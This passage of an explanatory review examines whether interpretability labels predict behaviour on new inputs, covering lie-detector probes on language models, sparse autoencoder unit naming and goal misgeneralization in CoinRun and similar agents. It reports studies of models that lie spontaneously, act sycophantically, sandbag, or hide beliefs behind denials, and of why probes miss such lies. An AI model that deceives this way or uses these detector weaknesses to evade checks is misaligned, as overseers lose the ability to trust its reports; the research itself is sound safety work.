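Some of these results are hard to interpret, as Jayabahu acknowledges. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the one fitted on ally trials had about 350, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement. A developer also may not have examples of known deception.

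A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. When a model had to infer the bit, a probe fitted on both contexts performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model that had to infer the bit deceived rivals reliably.

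A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### What else changes along with the truth?

In ordinary conversation, a model's true answers differ from its false ones in many ways besides being true. For example, they are usually the answers the model was more likely to give, and they usually follow the instructions it was given. Either property could serve as a *proxy* for truth, meaning a property that occurs with the intended one in training but may not later.

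von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated these properties from truth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them from the ordinary assistant and half from the same model playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

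They tested eight probes from earlier work. In the first test, each false answer came after a prompt that set up the character and each true answer came after the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both answers came after the character's prompt. In the third, the true answer broke an instruction that the false answer obeyed. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

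| What the probe's fitting data contrast | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a conversation | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and dishonest answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
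| New probe: true and false statements, some of them under orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes ranked the compliant wrong answer above the noncompliant right one, and the exception scored only 0.196 on the first test. To fit the new probe in the last row, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had been ordered to answer falsely, so that compliance no longer went with truth. Its perfect result on the third test is unsurprising, since they designed its fitting data to separate the two. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because its fitting data included no such characters.

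They expect that other proxies remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored nearly perfectly on all their tests for particular proxies, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

Wording can also be a proxy for lying. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that deny knowing an answer they have been shown to know. On these lies, a standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12. A rule that used no activations and only checked whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916. To remove this clue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At the model's middle layer, directions derived from its role-play of deceptive characters did no better than random directions might.

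Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a different direction. They put the same written denials after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction distinguished lies from honest replies in the same words on three of the four models, though barely on one of them. The label "knows the answer" is more specific than "lying", and here it led to better forecasts, though not for every model.

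### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of these probes learn from lies that a researcher has instructed a model to tell. The lies that developers worry about are usually told without instruction. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, separated the two kinds in test conversations where a model had sensitive information it might conceal. They measured how often a probe scored a deceptive reply above a truthful reply in the same conversation. For instructed lies, the figure was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.54 or 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the data used to fit the probe, and 0.53 or 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter model. At the threshold meant for actual use, the probe flagged 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's.

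The overall AUROC, 0.98 for the larger model, gave no hint of this, because only 122 of its 2,928 deceptive replies were spontaneous. Suppose a probe ranked every instructed lie correctly and only guessed about the spontaneous 4 percent. Its overall AUROC would be

0.96 × 1.00 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.98

A probe's poor performance on rare lies may not show up in training data, just as the horse unit's response to cows at night did not.

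However, Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken. The spontaneous lies it missed were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. A low score could partly reflect how little deception a reply contains. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes a similar point about probes in general. When a probe's score falls on new data, the network may represent the property less well, or the new data may carry less information about it, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

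*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer with different conversations. Each conversation gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it, and some gave the model an incentive to deceive without telling it to. The best probe fitted on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and a probe fitted on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception.

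Performance was much worse when Luikham's task required more than labeling replies as honest or deceptive. A classifier fitted on instructed examples correctly identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions, although it recognized nearly all the honest replies. "Spontaneous deception" evidently covers very different things in different datasets, so a probe's result on one dataset with that label is a poor guide to its result on another.

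When a model has been trained to lie, researchers must also establish that it is actually lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it or may be repeating it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They therefore trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. For example, one writes in its reasoning that the user is female, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. On models that had only been prompted to lie, three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the trained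 models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, which read the written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appeared there.

### When a probe does transfer

Other results are more encouraging. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
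- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a valid inference;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novels;
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong.

Each kind had about 1,200 statements, except the ethical kind, which had 4,000. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four. This would be hard to explain if each probe had learned only the vocabulary of its own subject.

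The same probes scored close to chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, *sycophantic lying*, the model gives up its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0 on this second dataset, and one that tracked whether the model was doing what the user expected would score near 1, so the actual result fits neither description.

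A probe fitted on all the domains together performed well on every one, about as well as the best separate probes. So a single direction can work across all of them, even though fitting on one domain doesn't find it. Variety may not always help, though. Al Zami and colleagues found that more varied role-play questions did not improve their directions on a large set of lies.

Ying and colleagues could also account for which probes transferred. They compared the direction w_A from one domain with the direction w_B from another, using

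cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here Σ describes how much the activations in the new domain vary and which of them vary together. Suppose, for example, that two activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and that two probes give them the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The probes' ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores Σ, is −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. With Σ included, their similarity is 0.995. The second activation hardly varies, so the probes give nearly the same ranking despite their opposite weights for it.

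This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data, which makes the result less surprising. A probe that gives nearly the same scores as one that already works there will also work. Calculating w_B also requires labeled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can test the first probe on them directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it in a domain without labeled examples.

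Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, came closer to a real forecast by fitting a probe on role-playing scenarios and testing it on other forms of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then limited the probe to a few of the 100 main directions along which its fitting data varied. When they chose those directions using labeled examples from the new domain, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. Those directions already contained information useful for detecting the other forms of deception, but the original probe had given too much weight to peculiarities of the role-playing scenarios.

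They also tried choosing the directions without any data from the new domains. A language model described each direction, based on the role-playing examples at its two extremes, and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. The 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 and 0.662. This is direct evidence that describing what a direction is about can help predict how it will behave on new data, but it comes from one model and one source dataset, and the gain on sandbagging was small.

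In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play harmful and harmless characters, then fitted probes using only the main directions in which the characters' activations differed. Across ten datasets of deception and sycophancy, these probes usually transferred better than ordinary ones. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the underlying contrast between deceptive and honest characters for a much larger model, it scored 0.148 at one layer on false denials of knowledge, a kind of lie that none of the original deceptive characters had told.

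### One "truth" or several?

A probe for one kind of truth can work on four others and nearly fail on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues think the model has both a general representation of truth and separate ones for particular purposes, as well as others in between. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process, which gave them five directions that each worked in every domain. After removing the more general directions, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and performed near chance in the rest.

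This shows that the activations contain both general and specific information about truth. It doesn't show how many contents there are, because a probe in a space with thousands of dimensions may combine several unrelated signals into one useful score. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a combination. When they altered the activations of a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, and the general one slightly weakened it. If content is limited to what later stages of a system can decode, as Heemskerk holds, this would be more reason to think that the specific directions are about truth than that the general one is. But the questions were all factual, which favored the directions fitted on facts.

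The directions can also change with further training. In Llama-70B, probes fitted on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model's chat-assistant training. New probes of the same kind, fitted after that training, scored 0.62. A forecaster would therefore have to recount the "truth" directions in each new version of a model.

Even a probe that worked in every domain might not measure truth. von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the facts, so "true" and "what the assistant normally says" are the same label throughout their data. The two differ whenever the assistant is wrong, and they can also start to differ without any change in the model. If a country moves its capital after training ends, the sentence that names the old capital becomes false, but the same prompt produces the same activations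 and score. We would expect that unchanged score from a probe for what the assistant normally says, but not from a probe for truth.

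## Do the names given to discovered features hold on new inputs?

Researchers who fit a probe decide in advance what they want to detect. Another approach is to break a network's activations into many units first and then examine what each unit responds to. This doesn't require labeled examples of lies or horses, and it may find something nobody thought to look for. But a person or program still has to name the units, and the names depend on which inputs they examined.

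### How a sparse autoencoder finds units

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to reproduce the activations of the first while using only a few of its own units at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted three of them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by the company Anthropic. For each token, the autoencoder first turns the model's list of activations x into an activation for each unit i:

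f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

This is the same calculation as a linear probe's score, except that negative scores become zero. The autoencoder then approximates x by adding up a fixed direction d_i for every active unit, in proportion to its activation:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts w_i, b_i, d_i and c to keep the average of this sum small:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i(x) |d_i|

The first term is the approximation error. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most units at zero for any given token, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The procedure uses only the model's activations, so the units it produces have no names.

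The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The autoencoders' approximations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's activations, so as much as 35 percent may have been missing from the description even on familiar text.

Many researchers switched from single neurons to autoencoder units because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. But autoencoder units belong to a second network that researchers fit to the original, while neurons are part of the original itself. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different units. A label may therefore apply to a unit that has no counterpart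 in another autoencoder for the same model.

### How a unit gets its name

To name a unit, researchers run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top 20 or so. A person or a language model then describes what those inputs have in common. This description leaves out the unit's weaker responses and can't cover kinds of input that the dataset doesn't contain.

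Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each unit. The text matched well when activations were strong, but less reliably when they were weak. For example, the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

This check measures *specificity*, which is how often the named thing is present when the unit is active. As with Dretske's formula, a forecaster also needs *sensitivity*, which is how often the unit is active when the named thing is present. Suppose a unit fires on 100 passages, 95 of which mention the bridge, in a dataset where 500 passages mention it. The specificity is 95 percent, but the sensitivity is only 19 percent. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure, partly because it is hard to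 collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

The researchers were more thorough with a unit that responded to a misspelled variable name in a computer program. It didn't respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it wasn't detecting typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typing errors in code. They settled on the label "code error", and suspected that other units covered other kinds of error. Like the peephole experiment with ravens, each test used a case where rival labels led to different predictions. Automatic labeling of millions of units usually keeps the first guess without running such tests.

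### Labels on familiar and shifted images

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested automatic labels on new kinds of image. They studied an image classifier trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, and fitted an autoencoder with 2,048 units to each of four layers. For each unit, they gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that excited it most and asked for a one-sentence description. (A caption in the paper puts the number at nine.)

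They then collected 200 familiar images and two sets of 200 shifted images. One shifted set showed subjects outside the classifier's categories, such as handwritten digits and medical scans. The other showed familiar subjects in altered form, such as corrupted photographs. For each image, they took the three most active units in each layer and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each unit's label could apply to the image.

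The labels of active units matched familiar images more often than they matched either kind of shifted image, and the gap was larger in later layers, where labels tend to be more abstract. Karmacharya and colleagues plot the agreement rates but don't give the values, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. With 200 images in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of several percentage points.

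GPT-5.5 both wrote the labels and judged them, with instructions to reject a label only if it clearly didn't fit. This leniency probably raised agreement in all three groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. A harder problem is that GPT-5.5 may sometimes have rejected an accurate label because it couldn't recognize the subject of a badly corrupted picture.

The autoencoder's design may also have contributed. This version always keeps a fixed number of units, 128 or 384 depending on the layer, and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Some units will be active for a medical scan even if none of the 2,048 has a label that fits it. The researchers also checked only active units, so they would have missed a "striped cat" unit that failed to respond to a blurred tabby.

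The study mainly aimed to detect unfamiliar images, which is useful to anyone deciding when to distrust a label. Karmacharya and colleagues averaged the unit activations for each category, then measured how closely a new image's activations matched the average for the category the classifier chose. The score does not use the labels. It distinguished familiar images from images of subjects outside the categories with an average AUROC of 0.924, but only 0.726 on the hardest set.

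### Three ways for a label to fail

Low agreement on shifted images doesn't reveal what went wrong. The unit may respond to new inputs in a way that its label doesn't suggest, as the barn unit did with cows at night. An autoencoder can have a different problem, which is that its units no longer add up to a good approximation of what the network is doing. A label may also have been wrong from the start, and the new images may only have exposed the mistake. These failures have different symptoms and different remedies:

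| What went wrong | How to tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's response to new inputs no longer follows the label | The label predicts well on fresh familiar inputs but badly on new ones | Test the unit on new inputs and revise the label |
| The units no longer fit the network's activations | The approximation is much worse on new inputs | Adapt or refit the autoencoder |
| The label was wrong from the start | The label predicts badly even on fresh familiar inputs | Test rival labels on more varied data |

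An observer can also interpret a unit correctly and still mispredict the network's output. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) describes unfamiliar medical images that a classifier confidently assigned to a class, although the units usually active for that class barely responded. An expert who examined one example noted that it lacked the clinical signs typical of the class, so the units' weak response was consistent with their labels. But someone who inferred from that response that the classifier would not choose the class would have been wrong.

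### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The best-known case of names that were wrong from the start involves BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neuron 221 in the model's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the neuron activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing name for the neuron, but that name would not have fit the other two.

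Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. It appeared when only the sample used for naming changed. Neither sample was a distribution shift for the network, because BERT's developers had trained it on both Wikipedia and the same collection of novels.

To find out how common the illusion was, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained a neuron's top-scoring sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-scoring sets, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

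The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern among the top inputs is weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in random directions to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each dataset lie mostly in their own region, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and to resemble one another.

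They didn't conclude that every pattern was an illusion. They distinguished *global* concepts, which become more common as one moves in a given direction from any starting point, from *dataset-level* concepts, which do so only among sentences like those in one dataset. As a rough test, they checked whether particular words became steadily more common or steadily less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs. It happened in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets for 7.4 percent of pairs, not much more than the 6 percent expected if the results for the two datasets were unrelated.

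### When the dataset shapes the units too

The choice of dataset affects only the names given to neurons, but with an autoencoder it also affects which units exist. The interpretability company Goodfire tried several combinations of data for an autoencoder on Llama-3-8B. It reports in *understanding and steering llama 3* that a collection of chatbot conversations produced the most effective units for chat applications.

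Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied the effect of the dataset more directly. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known properties, including subject and sentiment, and made scientific subjects and positive sentiment occur together increasingly often. One type of autoencoder got worse at identifying the properties only once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Another type, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, continued to identify them well at every correlation tested. But without some further assumption, no method can separate two properties that always occur together. A unit fitted to such data could equally well be called "science" or "positive", much as Jayabahu's probe could be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

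Researchers have therefore tried to adapt autoencoders to the data they will use them on. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, list several attempts from 2025, such as refitting the autoencoder to text written by the model itself. Their own method treats the problem as geometric. An autoencoder approximates activations by adding up directions it has learned, but after a shift the activations may vary mostly in other directions.

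An example with two activations shows how this makes the approximation worse. Suppose all the familiar activations lie along the direction (1, 0), and the autoencoder has learned only that direction. If a new input produces the activations (0.8, 0.6), the best available approximation is (0.8, 0). The missing part accounts for 0.6² = 0.36, or 36 percent, of the squared length. The autoencoder's units could all respond as their labels describe, and the approximation would still leave out that 36 percent.

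Lim and colleagues first rotate the autoencoder's output directions toward those in which the new activations vary most, then adjust them to approximate those activations better. For GPT-2, an older language model, this takes half a second and uses about 2,000 unlabeled activations. They tested this by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and measuring the change in the network's prediction error. On prompts designed to elicit false answers, the method reduced that change from 0.0406 to 0.0017.

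The method improves the fit but doesn't check the names. It leaves the units' activations unchanged, so an automatic label based on the inputs that excite a unit would stay the same. But it changes what each unit contributes to the approximation. Using a close relative of the autoencoder, Lim and colleagues compared the contributions of three units before and after the adjustment, in an example where GPT-2 predicts the word "American". On balance, the units favored other words over nationalities before the adjustment, with a score of −0.55, and favored nationalities afterward, with a score of 1.39. Lim and colleagues warn that keeping a unit's activations does not guarantee that its meaning or effects stay the same.

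### Units that responded as their names suggested

Some labels have stayed accurate on inputs very different from those that produced them. Templeton and colleagues fitted their autoencoders entirely to text, but the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. It was the most active unit on average for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. These results support the label, though they test its sensitivity only on a small scale.

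Units also responded to both concrete and abstract cases. One responded to code with security flaws, to general discussion of such flaws, and to pictures of people getting past security measures. Another responded to discussion of "backdoors", which give secret access to a computer system, and to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive. A narrow label such as "backdoors in software" would not have predicted the response to the jewelry, but a broader one such as "hidden access" might have.

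Templeton and colleagues suggest that if this is typical, an autoencoder fitted to text that discusses a danger in general terms might also detect specific instances of it. They call the evidence very preliminary. Pictures were new to the autoencoder, but Claude could already process them and may have learned to represent a bridge in much the same way whether it came from a sentence or a photograph. The result is good evidence that a label can carry over between kinds of input the network has learned to connect, but weaker evidence about inputs it hasn't learned to connect. The units examined most closely also had straightforward interpretations, so their success doesn't indicate how often a randomly chosen label would carry over.

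Results on practical tasks are mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that autoencoder features improved generalization to off-distribution data. For language models, Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 Google DeepMind report in which such features did worse off-distribution than the model's ordinary activations.

### Does a neuron have one main job?

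In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image classifier behind much of that evidence was easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with the same size and training data and later improvements to the architecture. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

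*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at Anthropic, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the name "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name, and someone who looked only at those inputs might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

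Their approach has an advantage for prediction. When such a neuron is active, it multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. The weights determine that list, so a new input can change the size and sign of the neuron's contribution but not its direction. A name based on the contribution should therefore be less sensitive to the choice of dataset, although predicting when the neuron will be active is a separate problem.

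None of these headline figures compares familiar inputs with shifted ones. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters because people want interpretability largely for situations they did not expect. In Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that short descriptions can predict when neurons fire, but they also describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. If that mode appeared in one passage in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 passages would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, while a network deployed to read storm reports might encounter it often.

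A neuron that responds to only one kind of thing can still have the wrong name. The barn unit would be an example if it responded only to large animals of one even tone.

Goodfire's paper also claims that a network needs only a small share of its neurons at any moment. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised one model's prediction error by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so predicting its output from labels would require getting far more labels right.

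A follow-up experiment came closer to testing whether names predict what neurons do on new inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text based on what activated them and what they contributed, without fitting anything to labeled examples. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

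## What does attributing a goal predict when the environment changes?

A goal describes the behavior of a whole system, whereas a label such as "code error" describes one part of a network, so an observer can get that label right and still be wrong about what the network will do. Someone who says that a game-playing agent "wants the coin" expects it to reach the coin wherever the coin is, and to look for another route if something blocks the usual one. This is a content label because it connects the agent to something in the world. The label is also short, because it names an outcome without specifying the movements that lead to it. Dennett's intentional stance similarly lets an observer predict a chess program's moves without knowing its weights.

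As long as the coin stays in one place, an observer could predict the agent's behavior as well from its usual route as from a goal. Attributing a goal matters for prediction once the coin moves.

### The coin that moved

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the agent's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. But in every training level, the character started on the left and the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

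The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues an outcome other than the one its developers rewarded.

An agent that often gets the coin in the new levels may not be looking for it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later run of the experiment, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind made the coin invisible to test more directly whether agents were looking for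 it. Their agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they had mostly been running into the coin by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much less likely to miss it and run to the end. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20 percent of each training level, and the resulting agents could collect coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on the corner until the cheese's possible positions in training covered quite a large area.

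### Which label would have worked?

"Go right" clearly describes the agents better than "get the coin". But Langosco and colleagues arrived at that label by watching what the agents did when the coin moved, and several other labels fit the same behavior. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. An agent could also have learned to run to the wall at the end of the level.

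Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall to distinguish between two of these labels. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this agent went through it all 114 times.

| Level | "Get the coin" | "Reach the end wall" | "Go right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end, as in training | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Ran to the right end |
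| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Runs to the right end | Runs to the right end | Usually ran to the right end |
| End wall that the agent can walk through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through the wall |

This is better evidence for "go right" than the label's fit with the earlier levels, because the label's prediction could have been wrong at the wall. Other labels, such as "get as far as possible from the start", also fit the behavior. A level that ran from right to left would distinguish between those two.

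An observer who looked inside the agent might still have chosen the wrong label. The network outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. Across 950 images from the game, this estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. Someone inferring the agent's goal from this estimate would probably have concluded that it wanted to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what it did next.

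### Losing an ability or using it for something else

Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure that nobody intended. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each game. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of the agent but sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

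The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It kept following even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received, which gave it enough information to detect that something was wrong.

When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was also a failure on new inputs, but the agent no longer behaved coherently. "It will follow its partner" is a good forecast when the partner gets the order wrong, but not when the view is upside down. Attributing a goal helps predict behavior only if the agent keeps the abilities it needs to pursue that goal, and we can't tell from the attribution when those abilities will fail.

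Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell these failures apart from an agent's path, τ. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agent(τ), the average probability of the path over all the goals an agent might have;
- p_device(τ), its average probability over mechanisms that aren't pursuing any goal.

If the agent scores badly but p_agent(τ) is larger, it is probably pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the possible goals were the squares the agent could reach. One agent went to the square where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7 percent for another agent, which had memorized a single route and got lost when it started somewhere else. But the method needs a list of possible goals, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful one is hard to draw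 up for a more complicated environment.

Shah and colleagues do not need such a list because they use a looser definition. They call an agent's behavior *consistent with* a goal if the agent does that task well in that setting. The agent need not represent the goal internally, and its behavior may be consistent with several goals at once. Their paper lists the partner-following agent's goal as "imitate demonstration", while a Google DeepMind blog post (2022) calls it "follow the red agent". Both labels lead to the same forecast for a red partner that visits spheres, but they could lead to different forecasts for a green partner or for a red one that wanders without visiting anything.

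Sometimes an agent's behavior falls between what the obvious goal attributions predict. In another game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, with shields it could pick up for protection against monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps and nearly always had monsters, while the test games lasted 200 steps. "Collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" both fit the training games. After the monsters had gone, the agent still gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. But it responded somewhat to the change, which it would not have done if it had simply wanted shields. Shah and colleagues accept that their account predicts only that training could produce more than one goal, not which one it will produce.

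### How rare can the revealing levels be?

The CoinRun result raises the question of how many training levels must separate the coin from the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call the goal the developers intend the *true goal*, and a goal that leads to similar behavior in most training levels a *proxy goal*. In their main example, the true goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

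Let V(π, θ) be the average score, from 0 to 1, that a policy π earns in level θ under the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a constant C below the highest possible score. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from a small α in training to a larger β in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

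Now consider a mouse that always goes to the corner. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

After the shift, it can lose more than C on each distinguishing level:

average loss in use > β · C

If α is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in use. Training doesn't always find the best policy, and if it stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average score, it may stop at the mouse's. If α is zero, even perfect training might produce the corner-seeking mouse. Friedl and colleagues proved a general lemma to the same effect for goals that training doesn't separate.

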